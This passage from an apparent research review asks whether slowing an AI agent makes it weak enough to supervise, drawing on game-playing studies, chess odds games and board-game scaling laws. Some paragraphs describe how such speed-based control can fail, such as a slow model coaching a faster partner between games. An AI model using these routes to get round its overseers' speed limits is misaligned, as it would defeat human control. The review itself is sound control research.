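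Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the opponents. The built-in fighters have weaknesses that a player can exploit by repeating the same move, and an agent that makes fewer decisions finds such a trick more easily because it has fewer choices to learn. The tricks did not carry over to eleven characters the agent had never met. Against these, the agent with one decision per second won 10% of its games on average, and none against the six hardest. An agent whose action length varied at random between 4 and 16 frames won the most, about a third. These figures are rough because there were only 20 games per opponent.

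This result weakens any slowdown experiment against a fixed script, including Leong's. His script did not exploit his agent's slowness, while slowness helped these agents exploit their scripts, so both curves depend as much on the opponent as on the slowed player. The result also shows that a longer interval between decisions helps during training, which an experimenter could mistake for a benefit during play.

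*Success, Strategy and Skill* (Archibald, Altman and Shoham, 2010) used simulated billiards to vary separately how accurately a player carried out its shots, how long it could plan and how sophisticated its strategy was. A slowdown tends to mix these causes of success. Intelligent planning contributed most when the player's execution was imperfect. A player that hardly ever misses can manage without careful positioning, so it gains little from extra thinking time. If accuracy counts as part of "quality", this is a problem for Leong's product, in which a given increase in speed multiplies every player's power by the same factor.

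### How strength falls as an agent slows

Cutting an agent's computation and delaying its actions have different effects. The clearest evidence on computation comes from Muppidi's board games, which included Go matches between players with different fixed search budgets. A player with 64 simulations scored 0.713 against one with 32, and 0.868 against one with 16. These scores correspond to Elo leads of 158 and 327 points, so each halving of the budget lowers the rating by about 160 points. This nearly constant drop is close to the straight line that Leong's product predicts, and its size is not far from the 120 points per halving that the product's simplest form gives.

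Halving the search has a less regular effect in Hex. Cutting it from 128 simulations to 32 lowers the player's rating by about 141 Elo points, from 32 to 8 by about 45, and from 8 to 2 by about 35. Each of these cuts is two halvings, so the loss per halving falls from about 70 points to fewer than 20. On the smallest budgets, the player already relies mostly on its network, which a slowdown does not affect. A player with a strong enough network would therefore keep much of its strength however little time it had to search.

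Tree search declines gradually in both games because it is an *anytime* method, meaning it has a best move so far whenever time runs out. R1 has no answer until it finishes, which is why cutting its budget from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens could take it from a good score in Overcooked to nothing.

Lateness tends to cause a sudden drop in performance because the game itself has deadlines. Shin and colleagues built a simple example, a simulated conveyor belt on which a decision counts only if it arrives within 400 milliseconds. Delays beyond the deadline eliminated the difference in quality between the script and the network, since late decisions didn't count however good they were. In a game like this, extra capability cannot make up for a slowdown unless it lets the agent decide sooner or further ahead.

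*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with current models. Agents attempted identical tasks in six simple games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, with the game paused during each reply, running at normal speed, and running at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, beat the faster decision model Jev in five of the six. At normal speed, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per reply, while Jev took about half a second. Because GPT-6.1-sol's score was already close to zero at normal speed, the two faster settings can reveal little more about it.

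Speed mattered less among the models that answered within a second. The fastest model took 0.25 seconds and averaged 7.42, while the highest-scoring one took 0.82 seconds and averaged 16.62. Faster game clocks generally lowered scores, but not in every game. In Bird, where the player flaps to pass between pipes, Jev did no worse with the game running than with it paused. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because the agent can schedule several flaps in advance, much as TextStarCraft II lets its model queue commands. They didn't test this by removing the schedule.

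A slow player can still win if the game has few fatal deadlines. In one of *OmniGameArena*'s two-player games, GPT-5.5 had the highest win rate when delays counted on the game clock, although it took about 16 seconds per decision and the others took 4 to 7. The delays reduced each player to about 18 actions per game, and many games ended in draws. A slower player made fewer moves in that game but could compensate by making better ones. Tic-tac-toe with an action ratio works the same way, since the slower player gets fewer turns but always sees the current position. Pong is more like the conveyor belt, because a paddle that arrives late misses the ball.

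A model that is too slow to play well can still help a faster one prepare. GPT-6.1-sol could do almost nothing when it played at its own speed. Pan and colleagues had it study the failures of a faster model, Jev, between games, try corrections with the game paused or slowed, and write short instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 on tasks that neither model had practised, with GPT-6.1-sol taking no part in play. This is a serious gap in plans to control a strong system by slowing it, because the system can still prepare a faster partner before the game.

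## Does a slowed agent lose because it is slow or because it never trained at that speed?

DeepSeek R1 lost most of its score when Wen and colleagues shortened its time per step, but they had not trained it to play against a clock. If they had trained it at the faster pace, it might have lost much less. The *off-policy handicap* is the part of the loss that comes from this lack of training.

Practice at the slowed speed matters because good play at one speed ratio can be bad play at another. In tic-tac-toe at equal speed, a player can wait to block a line until the opponent needs only one more mark. At 1:2 the opponent can place two marks in a row, so the slowed player has to block lines that are still two marks short. In Pong, an agent that can turn its paddle at any moment can follow the ball, but one that can turn it only a tenth as often has to predict where the ball will arrive and commit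 to going there. An agent that learned at 1:1 and then plays at 1:10 therefore has the wrong habits as well as fewer actions.

A second training run can separate these effects. Let R(a, b) be the Elo rating of an agent that trained at speed a and plays at speed b, where 1 is full speed and s is the slower speed. Then

R(1, 1) − R(1, s) = [R(1, 1) − R(s, s)] + [R(s, s) − R(1, s)]

The left side is the loss that a simple slowdown experiment measures. The first bracket is the loss from slowness itself, since each agent plays at the speed it trained at. The second bracket is the off-policy handicap. An experimenter who trains only the full-speed agent measures only the sum and can't tell how large each part is.

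This matters for safety because a developer might use the combined loss to argue that a slowed system is weak enough to supervise. The part of the loss that comes from never having trained at the slow speed would disappear once the system had practised at it. Its operators would probably want it to practise, since they would have little use for a system that works badly at the only speed they allow.

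### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players even out a mismatch by removing some of the stronger side's pieces, which they call giving *odds*. Giving odds raises the same problem as slowing an agent down, because an engine that learned with a full set of pieces has to play without some of them. Developers later trained an engine for this handicap, so its results can be compared with those of an engine that had no such training.

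In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. Stockfish played at the highest level on the website Lichess, with one second per move. Its rating was about 3549, while titotal's was about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. By the Elo formula, titotal would win about one in 1.3 million games with all the pieces on the board.

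Stockfish won only one game in ten against titotal when it played without its queen, and two games out of four without two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win. Titotal also played a few games against Stockfish without a knight and found them hopeless. Titotal argued from these results that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a far more intelligent opponent, and that people facing a hostile AI might therefore win.

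Commenters raised two objections. Stockfish's developers hardly train it on games that start with a piece missing, and its own play would never lead to such a position, whereas the human could play normally. Stockfish also chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. One commenter doubted the first objection because an engine examines many bad lines during its search, so it often evaluates positions without a queen.

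The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, found evidence for both objections. They began with ordinary networks and a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as they removed more pieces. Missing bishops caused particular trouble, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there. A wrong assumption about the opponent would not cause this mistake, so unfamiliarity with the positions was part of the problem.

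The developers then trained a network for odds games, using knight-odds games between the earlier version and an engine that imitates strong human players, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). Playing without a knight, the new version won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus ten seconds per move. The best earlier result at this handicap and time limit was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches against grandmasters. Those scores are about 400 Elo points apart, though the opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial. In May 2025, the knight-odds bot beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, by 14–2 in blitz, chess with a few minutes per player (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025).

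The gap is larger at queen odds. titotal, whose rating in Lichess's rapid games was about 1600, won nine of ten games against Stockfish playing without a queen, which puts Stockfish at roughly 1220 on that scale. The Leela developers rate their queen-odds bot at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the human has. Even the lower figure is nearly 800 points above Stockfish's. Ten games leave a lot of uncertainty, but the gap would still be more than 450 points if titotal's true win rate were only 60%. Part of the gap may come from thinking time, since more of it helps the human and titotal doesn't mention using a clock.

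Lichess games may also overstate the bots' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) plots how often people of each rating beat a bot that plays with various sets of pieces missing. Gillen suspected that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder game, while people who lose keep trying, and that many copy the bot's fast pace. Gillen guessed that these effects inflate the ratings by a couple of hundred points, which would explain some but not most of the 800. However, the bot learned from a model of average human play, and Gillen notes that it could in principle adapt to each opponent's typical mistakes. Even a trained engine's results therefore set only a lower limit on what is possible at a given handicap.

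titotal's broader point survives in a weaker form. One commenter on Gillen's post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, eventually beat the bot when it started without its bishops and knights. A large enough handicap still decides the game, but titotal's experiment badly underestimated how large it has to be.

### A wrong picture of the opponent

Besides training, changing how an engine searches can reduce the handicap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) does this with Leela. In ordinary tree search, the more often the program examines a position, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. An engine playing without a queen therefore finds good answers to all its own tricks and stops trying them, even though a human might miss those answers.

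Joshi's method searches normally up to a fixed number of visits to each of the opponent's positions. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies, and draws later replies at random in those proportions. The simulated opponent keeps making the mistakes of a shallow search, while the engine continues to search its own moves in full. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the two methods won these shares of their games:

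| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If an experimenter slows the engine by cutting its search from 20,000 positions to 800, its win rate rises by ten points with ordinary search but falls by 24 points with Joshi's search. With ordinary search, then, slowing the engine appears to make it stronger. Poor adaptation can therefore change the direction of a slowdown curve as well as its height.

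A slowed game-playing agent could have a similar fault. If its search still gives the opponent one move per turn when the opponent really gets two, searching deeper only produces more detailed plans based on the wrong rules. The experimenter can correct the rules used in the search, but the network that guides it may still evaluate positions poorly until it has trained under the new rules.

### Opponents need practice too

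The weaker, faster player can also be unfamiliar with the conditions, which biases the result the other way. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the engine played without its queen and the human without a knight. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, lost more games than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20–14. He said that many earlier fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Both players in a slowdown experiment need training at the new speed ratio, or the result may reflect only which of them adapts better to an unfamiliar game.

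Leela's chess bots always move quickly, so a change in the time limit mainly affects the human. Their games are therefore a rough slowdown experiment with players who have practised at both speeds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which the engine played without one of its rooks. In blitz, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, its performance rating was 2909 against players from the world's top 50. With 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, it was 2321 against weaker players, from strong amateurs to international masters. The developers conclude that the extra time improves human play by about 600 Elo points at these odds, versus the usual estimate of about 500 in normal chess.

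Over 60 moves, the longer limit allows 24 times as much thinking, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth about 130 points. That is close to the 120 points in the simplest form of Leong's product, but with only two time limits, we can't tell whether every doubling is worth the same. Many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would exaggerate the gap.

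### Training a language model against the clock

For time pressure, the most direct test is *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). It used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, to play Frogger and Snake. Some copies trained in games that waited for them, and others trained against a clock. Time was measured in tokens, as in Wen's experiments, but the pressure was far higher because the game moved on every 50 to 400 tokens, compared with Wen's 4,000 to 32,000.

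Each game had three training tasks and one that the agents saw only in testing. In Frogger, they practised crossing a road, crossing it sideways and visiting numbered squares on the way. The new task was to cross and come back. In Snake, the new task was to eat five numbered items in order. Every reported score is an average over 256 starting positions not seen in training, with eight attempts at each.

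When the step shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the synchronously trained agent lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. The agent with the full real-time training lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. These percentages probably understate the difference, because they compare each agent with its own score at 400 tokens, where the synchronous agent already did poorly. At that speed, it completed only 49% of the round trips in Frogger, while the real-time agent completed 95%.

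The real-time training made three changes:

- **Real-time practice.** The game keeps running during training, so the agent experiences what happens when it doesn't answer in time.
- **Observations during reasoning.** In the standard arrangement, the agent sees the new state only after it has acted. Here the program adds each new state to the model's text as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of its reasoning, so the agent can change its mind before a car arrives.
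- **A gradual increase in pressure.** Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step and gets faster every 40 updates until it reaches the target. For a target of 50 tokens, each stage shortens the step by about a fifth.

Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | Synchronous training | + real-time practice | + observations during reasoning | + gradual increase in pressure |
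|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Familiar tasks, 100 tokens | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| New task, 200 tokens | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| New task, 100 tokens | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| New task, 50 tokens | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The table allows a rough estimate of the off-policy handicap. No agent can score more than 1, so the synchronous agent's total loss at 50 tokens is at most 0.98 on familiar tasks. The full training recovered 0.83, or about 85% of that maximum, and about 60% of the maximum on the new task. Lack of practice therefore explains most of the loss that seemed to come from slowness, although part of the recovery comes from the second change, which gives the agent newer information during play as well as in training.

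The last column shows that training at the test speed is not always enough. At 100 tokens on familiar tasks, an agent that trained at that speed from the start scored 0.57, while one that reached it gradually scored 0.90. An experimenter who trained the agent at the test speed but left out the gradual increase would have greatly overestimated how much slowness lowers the score. Better training might reduce the remaining loss further, so R(s, s) in the formula depends on how well the agent was trained.

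Another agent trained under the same pressure shows this too. It used a method called S1, which cuts off the model's reasoning in time for it to act at every step. It lost 43% of its reward on familiar tasks and 54% on new ones. In the round-trip version of Frogger, at 50 tokens per step, it never died while still reasoning, but it made a fatal move in 76% of its games. In every game, the synchronous agent died before it could act. The agent with the full training completed 69% of the trips, ran out of time in 19% and made a fatal move in 12%.

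In Wen's experiments, R1 may have fallen behind the reactive agent at shorter steps partly because it had not trained at those speeds. Schneider and colleagues also trained an agent that never reasons before acting, and their reasoning agent matched or beat it at every speed, even with only 50 tokens per step. However, the two studies used different models and games.

The study covers one small model in two simple games without an opponent. It trained a separate agent for each target speed, so it tests whether practice carries over to a new task at a familiar speed, but not to a new speed. A system trained at half speed might still be poorly prepared to play at a tenth of full speed.

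### What practice does not recover

Researchers faced this problem years earlier, when people complained that game-playing agents won through fast reactions. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presented agents that beat professional players at *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames per second. But the agents reacted within 33 milliseconds, while humans need more than 200.

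In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) slowed such agents down by queueing each chosen action so that it took effect a fixed number of steps later. The agents trained with this delay from the start and could see which actions were waiting, so they didn't have the usual handicap of being tested at a speed they had never trained at. They still did much worse. Across six Atari games, longer delays of up to a third of a second generally lowered the final score, with mixed results only in Ms. Pac-Man. In Melee, the agents learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards.

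One reason is that the agent can't observe what the game will look like when its action takes effect. In principle it can predict this from the current state and the queue of pending actions, but the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. With ten possible actions and a delay of six steps, there are a million possible queues for every state.

Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second network that predicts the game forward to the moment its action takes effect. When agents with equal delays trained against each other, the one that predicted the full delay clearly outperformed the ones that predicted half of it or none. It did slightly worse against the built-in opponent, which is easy to exploit without much foresight. Prediction also takes time, and at a delay of nine steps the agent ran too slowly to play a human.

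The agents then played Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, the agent without prediction lost all six games after seven days of training. The agent with prediction won three of eight after three days, and a version with slightly slower reactions won two of seven. With so few games, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one between zero wins in six and three in eight about one time in five. The matches between agents are better evidence that prediction helps.

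These experiments show that a delay can weaken even an agent that has always trained with it. But the remaining loss also depended on the agent's design, since a better network recovered part of it at the same reaction time. The loss in *At Human Speed* is therefore an upper limit on how much loss slowness itself causes, as is the loss in Schneider's experiment.

### Can a reasoning model adapt without training?

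Leong's answer was that reasoning models may adapt to a slower speed without training. If so, an experimenter could slow an existing model and get a fair result without retraining it at every ratio. People often adapt in a similar way. For example, a chess player who is suddenly short of time knows to avoid complicated positions.

The evidence so far from real-time games is mostly against him. The reasoning model R1 did poorly when Wen and colleagues shortened the steps, and they report a similar trend for proprietary models. More advanced methods for controlling R1's output changed the length of its answers only slightly, and cutting it off still ruined its score. In Pan's experiments, the newer GPT-6.1-sol scored almost nothing at normal game speed.

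However, these tests do not test Leong's idea fairly, because a model can adapt only if it can tell that time is passing, and R1 saw no new states while it planned. Schneider's agents gained a lot in some settings from seeing new states while they reasoned, but they had also trained that way. A fair test would need a frontier model without such training that receives the same updates and knows how fast the game is running.

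A slow model can also adapt by writing code or instructions that something faster carries out during play. Wen and colleagues had R1 write a short program to choose the actions. This helped in Freeway, which has a simple algorithmic solution, but in Snake and Overcooked the programs did worse than R1's ordinary plans. GPT-6.1-sol had more success writing instructions for Jev between games. The researchers set up both arrangements, so neither model discovered the approach on its own.

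Leong's idea is more plausible in turn-based games with an action ratio. The game pauses while the model thinks, and the rules can state that the opponent moves twice for each of the model's turns. A model that reasons well could work out that it has to block earlier. GPT-5.5's success as the slowest player in one *OmniGameArena* game suggests that a model can cope with having fewer turns without practice. It does not show the size of the off-policy handicap, which is how much better GPT-5.5 would have played with practice.

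## What do small board games show about how playing strength grows with compute?

A slowed agent recovers part of what it loses by practicing at the slower speed, but it needs more capability to make up the rest. In a board game, an experimenter can supply that capability with longer training or a larger network. Several researchers have measured how much strength extra training compute adds, and one of them also measured how much search that compute can replace. An experimenter can use their figures to make a rough forecast of a slowdown experiment's results.

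### Hex on seven sizes of board

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex. Two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides with a chain of cells wins. The same rules work on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. Hex cannot end in a draw, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on small boards, which provides a fixed standard for measuring an agent's strength.

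Jones used seven boards, from 3×3 to 9×9. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. Each run supplied many data points because later snapshots had received more training compute than earlier ones. He rated the snapshots by Elo, setting perfect play at zero so that weaker players had negative ratings. For each board, he then found the best rating any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training compute.

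These best ratings follow the same curve on every board when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve starts flat, because an agent with very little training plays no better than chance, then rises in a straight line and flattens again at zero, because no agent can beat perfect play. Jones fitted all seven boards with one formula, in which the slope is the same for every board and the two bends move steadily as the board grows.

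On the sloped part of the curve, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points. Each extra row on the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and the compute needed to improve on random play by about four. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 adds six rows, so perfect play takes about 7⁶, or 118,000, times as much compute. If the board gains a row and the agent's compute stays the same, the agent ends up about 420 Elo points further from perfect play.

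On larger boards, playing strength rises with compute over a wider range. This matters when choosing a board for a slowdown experiment, because on a tiny board most agents play either very badly or almost perfectly, and slowing either kind down changes little.

Because the pattern is regular, results on small boards can also predict results on larger ones. Jones fitted his formula to the smaller boards alone and forecast the curves for the bigger ones, and the forecasts improved as he included more boards. An experimenter could therefore test an idea on small boards, which need less compute, and estimate the result on a larger one, at least within the range where the pattern holds.

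### Two games in three

Jones summarized the slope with the rule of thumb that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two games in three. In his toy model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the largest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the largest, so the first player wins two times in three.

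The same argument works for any number of draws. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m), which gives odds of n to m and an Elo lead of 400 × log10(n/m). Ten times as many draws therefore add exactly 400 points, whatever distribution the numbers come from. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Agents Slow Down* for independent attempts at a task in which only the best attempt counts. They compare coding agents with this rate and find that several gained strength faster early in a session and more slowly later.

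Applied to Hex, the toy model suggests that more compute gives an agent a larger pool of strategies, and that the agent with the best strategy in its pool wins. Jones allowed that the match between the model and the Hex results might be a coincidence, and the match is not exact. At Jones's slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute adds 150 points, enough to win 70% of games, while the toy model predicts 67%. The difference grows with the gap in compute between the players. At ten times the compute, the toy model gives odds of 10 to 1 and Jones's slope gives nearly 18 to 1.

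The larger problem is that playing strength grows much more slowly with compute in other games. Random draws always give 400 Elo points for tenfold compute, so they cannot explain a game in which the gain is 220. The rule is useful for remembering Jones's result but is weak evidence about how the agents improve.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) found those lower slopes in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, where they trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop pieces into an upright grid, trying to line up four. Pentago players try to line up five on a six-by-six board, and after placing a piece they rotate one of the board's four quadrants by 90 degrees. A player has up to 288 possible moves in Pentago, compared with at most seven in Connect Four.

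Neumann and Gros described their results in terms of playing strength, written γ, instead of Elo. A player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, and its Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ). A straight line on a plot of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength grows as a power of compute:

γ ∝ C^α, where α = (Elo gained per tenfold compute) / 400

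They trained networks of many sizes and repeated each run six times from different random starting points. They then rated pools of 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. For comparison, the table includes a third game, Oware, in which training partly failed.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
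| Strength against training compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The third row follows from the first two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, the best size must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. Neumann and Gros found that this prediction fitted the sizes of the strongest agents at each budget well for both line games. They also found that training should stop well before an agent stops improving, because the remaining compute is better used on a larger network.

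An exponent of 0.55 means that ten times the training compute adds 220 Elo points, less than half of what Jones found, and that a player with twice the training compute wins only 59% of games. Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of roughly 1.3 from Jones's data and could not explain the difference. They suggest it might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their defaults and expect that tuning could change the exponents. Experimenters who want to know how much extra training makes up for a slowdown therefore need to measure the exponent for their own game and training method.

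The results for Connect Four and Pentago are more encouraging. Their exponents are almost identical even though the games offer very different numbers of moves, so a large tic-tac-toe board might well have a similar exponent.

Ratings from matches within one group of agents can mislead if the agents share habits. To check this, Neumann and Gros made a set of Connect Four players by adding different amounts of randomness to a perfect solver's moves. When they rated the agents using only games against these players, the exponent for network size hardly changed, so the scaling law probably doesn't just reflect how similar agents play each other.

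A fitted line can still fail outside the range of its data. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise both board-game studies for not validating their predictions. This criticism is fairer for Neumann and Gros than for Jones, who did use small boards to predict results on large ones. In two single-player video games, Zheng and colleagues found that Elo also rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and their fits predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger.

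### When larger networks play worse

In a follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros looked for the cause of these power laws. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. They found a similar pattern in the positions AlphaZero encounters. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of the nth most common position was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0.

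When board positions are ranked by how often they occur, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, mostly because of the way games branch. Every game of Connect Four starts with the empty board. If players moved at random, each of the seven positions after the first move would appear in about a seventh of the games, and each sequence of two moves in about a forty-ninth. Each move multiplies the number of positions and divides their frequency by the same factor. Random players produce nearly the same curve as trained ones.

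One theory uses Zipf's law to explain why larger language models perform better. In this theory, a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and a larger model has room for more of them. AlphaZero's errors fit the claim about learning order. Its estimates of who was winning were less accurate for rarer positions, even though these tend to come late in the game, where a conventional solver finds the answer much faster.

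To test for a causal link, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained agents chose their moves, which changed how often each position occurred. The slope of strength against network size also changed. But the theory's formula doesn't apply directly. It calculates how fast errors shrink with size by subtracting one from the Zipf exponent, so with exponents between 0.8 and 1.0 it would predict no improvement. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that no complete theory yet connects the frequency of positions to Elo.

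The idea is most useful for explaining failures. In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and in Checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, because Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings. In 2022, Neumann and Gros had suspected that the problem in Oware came from how their program gave positions to the network, as seed counts instead of zeros and ones.

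Their later explanation is that both games remove pieces from the board during play. The number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The larger Oware networks judged late positions better than the smaller networks did, but openings worse. The loss matters more than the gain, because even an unguided search can handle most endings, while openings require judgement. The largest network at first improved on early positions and later got worse at them. Leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

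Even in Oware, the best agents at each level of training compute followed a straight line over several orders of magnitude, because the large networks that failed were never among the best. That line alone therefore does not reveal the failure. Experimenters who use a larger network as a stronger player need to check that it is stronger, especially in games where pieces leave the board. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces.

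Board size can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In Chomp, two players take turns picking a square from a rectangular bar of chocolate and removing it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that on 9×9 and 10×10 bars, AlphaZero chose the same move as a perfect player on every winning turn in the recorded games. On a 9×10 bar, which has fewer squares than the 10×10, it matched the perfect player only 60.9% of the time, and on a 10×11 bar only 47.4%.

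Chomp is easy on a square bar because the first player can take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two equal arms, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Without that symmetry, Chomp is much harder. Jones could predict results on larger Hex boards from smaller ones because all his boards had the same shape and rules. An experimenter who changes either may not be able to make such predictions.

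### Converting lost search time into Elo

All these slopes describe training compute, but a slowdown affects computation during play. Jones studied how the two relate by varying how much his trained agents searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position, where the network alone chooses the move.

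From these results it is possible to estimate the cost of a slowdown, although Jones did not do so himself. Suppose that time buys an agent nothing except search. Ten times the training is worth 500 Elo points and replaces fifteen times the search, so fifteen times the search should be worth 500 points as well. Halving the search then costs

500 × log10(2) / log10(15) ≈ 128 Elo points

An agent that was evenly matched with its opponent would now win about 32% of its games. It would need 10^(log10(2)/log10(15)), or about 1.8, times as much training compute to be evenly matched again. Both figures are inferred on the assumption that the slope of 500 still applies when the amount of search changes.

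The result is close to the 120 points per halving in the simplest form of Leong's product of quality and speed. It also suggests that each time an agent's training compute rises by a factor of 1.8, its overseers would have to halve its search again to keep it level with the same opponent.

Training compute can be traded for search compute only on the sloped part of Jones's curves, where playing strength still rises with compute. Near perfect play, an agent can search less and lose little strength. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* includes a table of such trades from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report by two Epoch researchers, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). For tree search, the table gives a maximum range of 1.6 orders of magnitude, or about 40 times, in both training and search. That range drops suddenly to zero as the program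 approaches perfect play.

The lower limit matters more for control. If an agent normally searches 64 positions per move, six halvings reduce its search to one position. By the formula above, this lowers its strength by about 770 points, as much as 34 times the training compute would add. An agent with a larger lead would still be ahead without any search, so an overseer would have to take away turns or delay its moves instead.

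Direct measurements vary widely. Muppidi and colleagues' Go players lost about 160 points per halving, and their Hex players about 70 or less. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured a much wider range. He trained a small AlphaZero-style chess program and tested it with five amounts of search against versions of Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits:

| Searches per move | Elo | Average loss per halving, down to the row above |
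|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

(The last column is calculated from Braun's ratings, counting the network alone as one search.) The conversion works quite well up to 1,000 searches but badly beyond that. At 100,000 searches per move, cutting the thinking time of Braun's program by nine tenths would lower its rating by only 137 points.

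Some of this flattening may come from the tests. The program was set to examine four positions at once at 10,000 searches and sixteen at 100,000 to save time, and Braun notes that this can make a search less effective. Chess also allows draws, which made up 24 of 100 games in the most even match without search and 56 at the deepest setting. Draws pull both players' scores towards 50%, which reduces the measured gap. Tic-tac-toe has the same problem, but Hex doesn't because it can't end in a draw.

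Braun's work on compressing his program comes even closer to a slowdown experiment. He trained small networks to imitate larger ones, then played each against its teacher with different amounts of search. Slowing the teacher and speeding up the student by the same factor give the same ratio, so the results show how much extra speed a weaker player needs:

| Student's network | Searches per move, student : teacher | Student's rating relative to teacher |
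|---|---|---|
| 1.33 million parameters | 25 : 25 | −176 |
| 1.33 million parameters | 58 : 25 | −38 |
| 1.33 million parameters | 250 : 250 | −258 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 64 : 64 | −291 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 186 : 64 | −166 |
| 0.47 million parameters | 850 : 64 | about level |

Each doubling of the student's relative speed added about 113 points for the larger student and about 80 for the smaller one. The conversion from Jones's results is the right order of magnitude but probably too high for chess. The smaller student had about a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters and matched its teacher's strength when it searched about thirteen times as much, so both were doing about the same amount of network arithmetic per move. In this one pairing, network size and speed traded off almost exactly as Leong's product requires.

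The larger student's results fit less well with the idea that quality and speed simply multiply, which predicts that an equal speed-up for both sides would leave the gap unchanged. When both players searched ten times as much, the teacher's lead grew from 176 to 258 points. The teacher apparently made better use of the extra search because its network suggested better moves to examine. Researchers running a slowdown experiment therefore have to report how much each side searches as well as the ratio between them, since the same ratio can give different results at different amounts of search. Braun warns that flaws in this student's training data and in its teacher make the exact gaps an unreliable guide to his final program.

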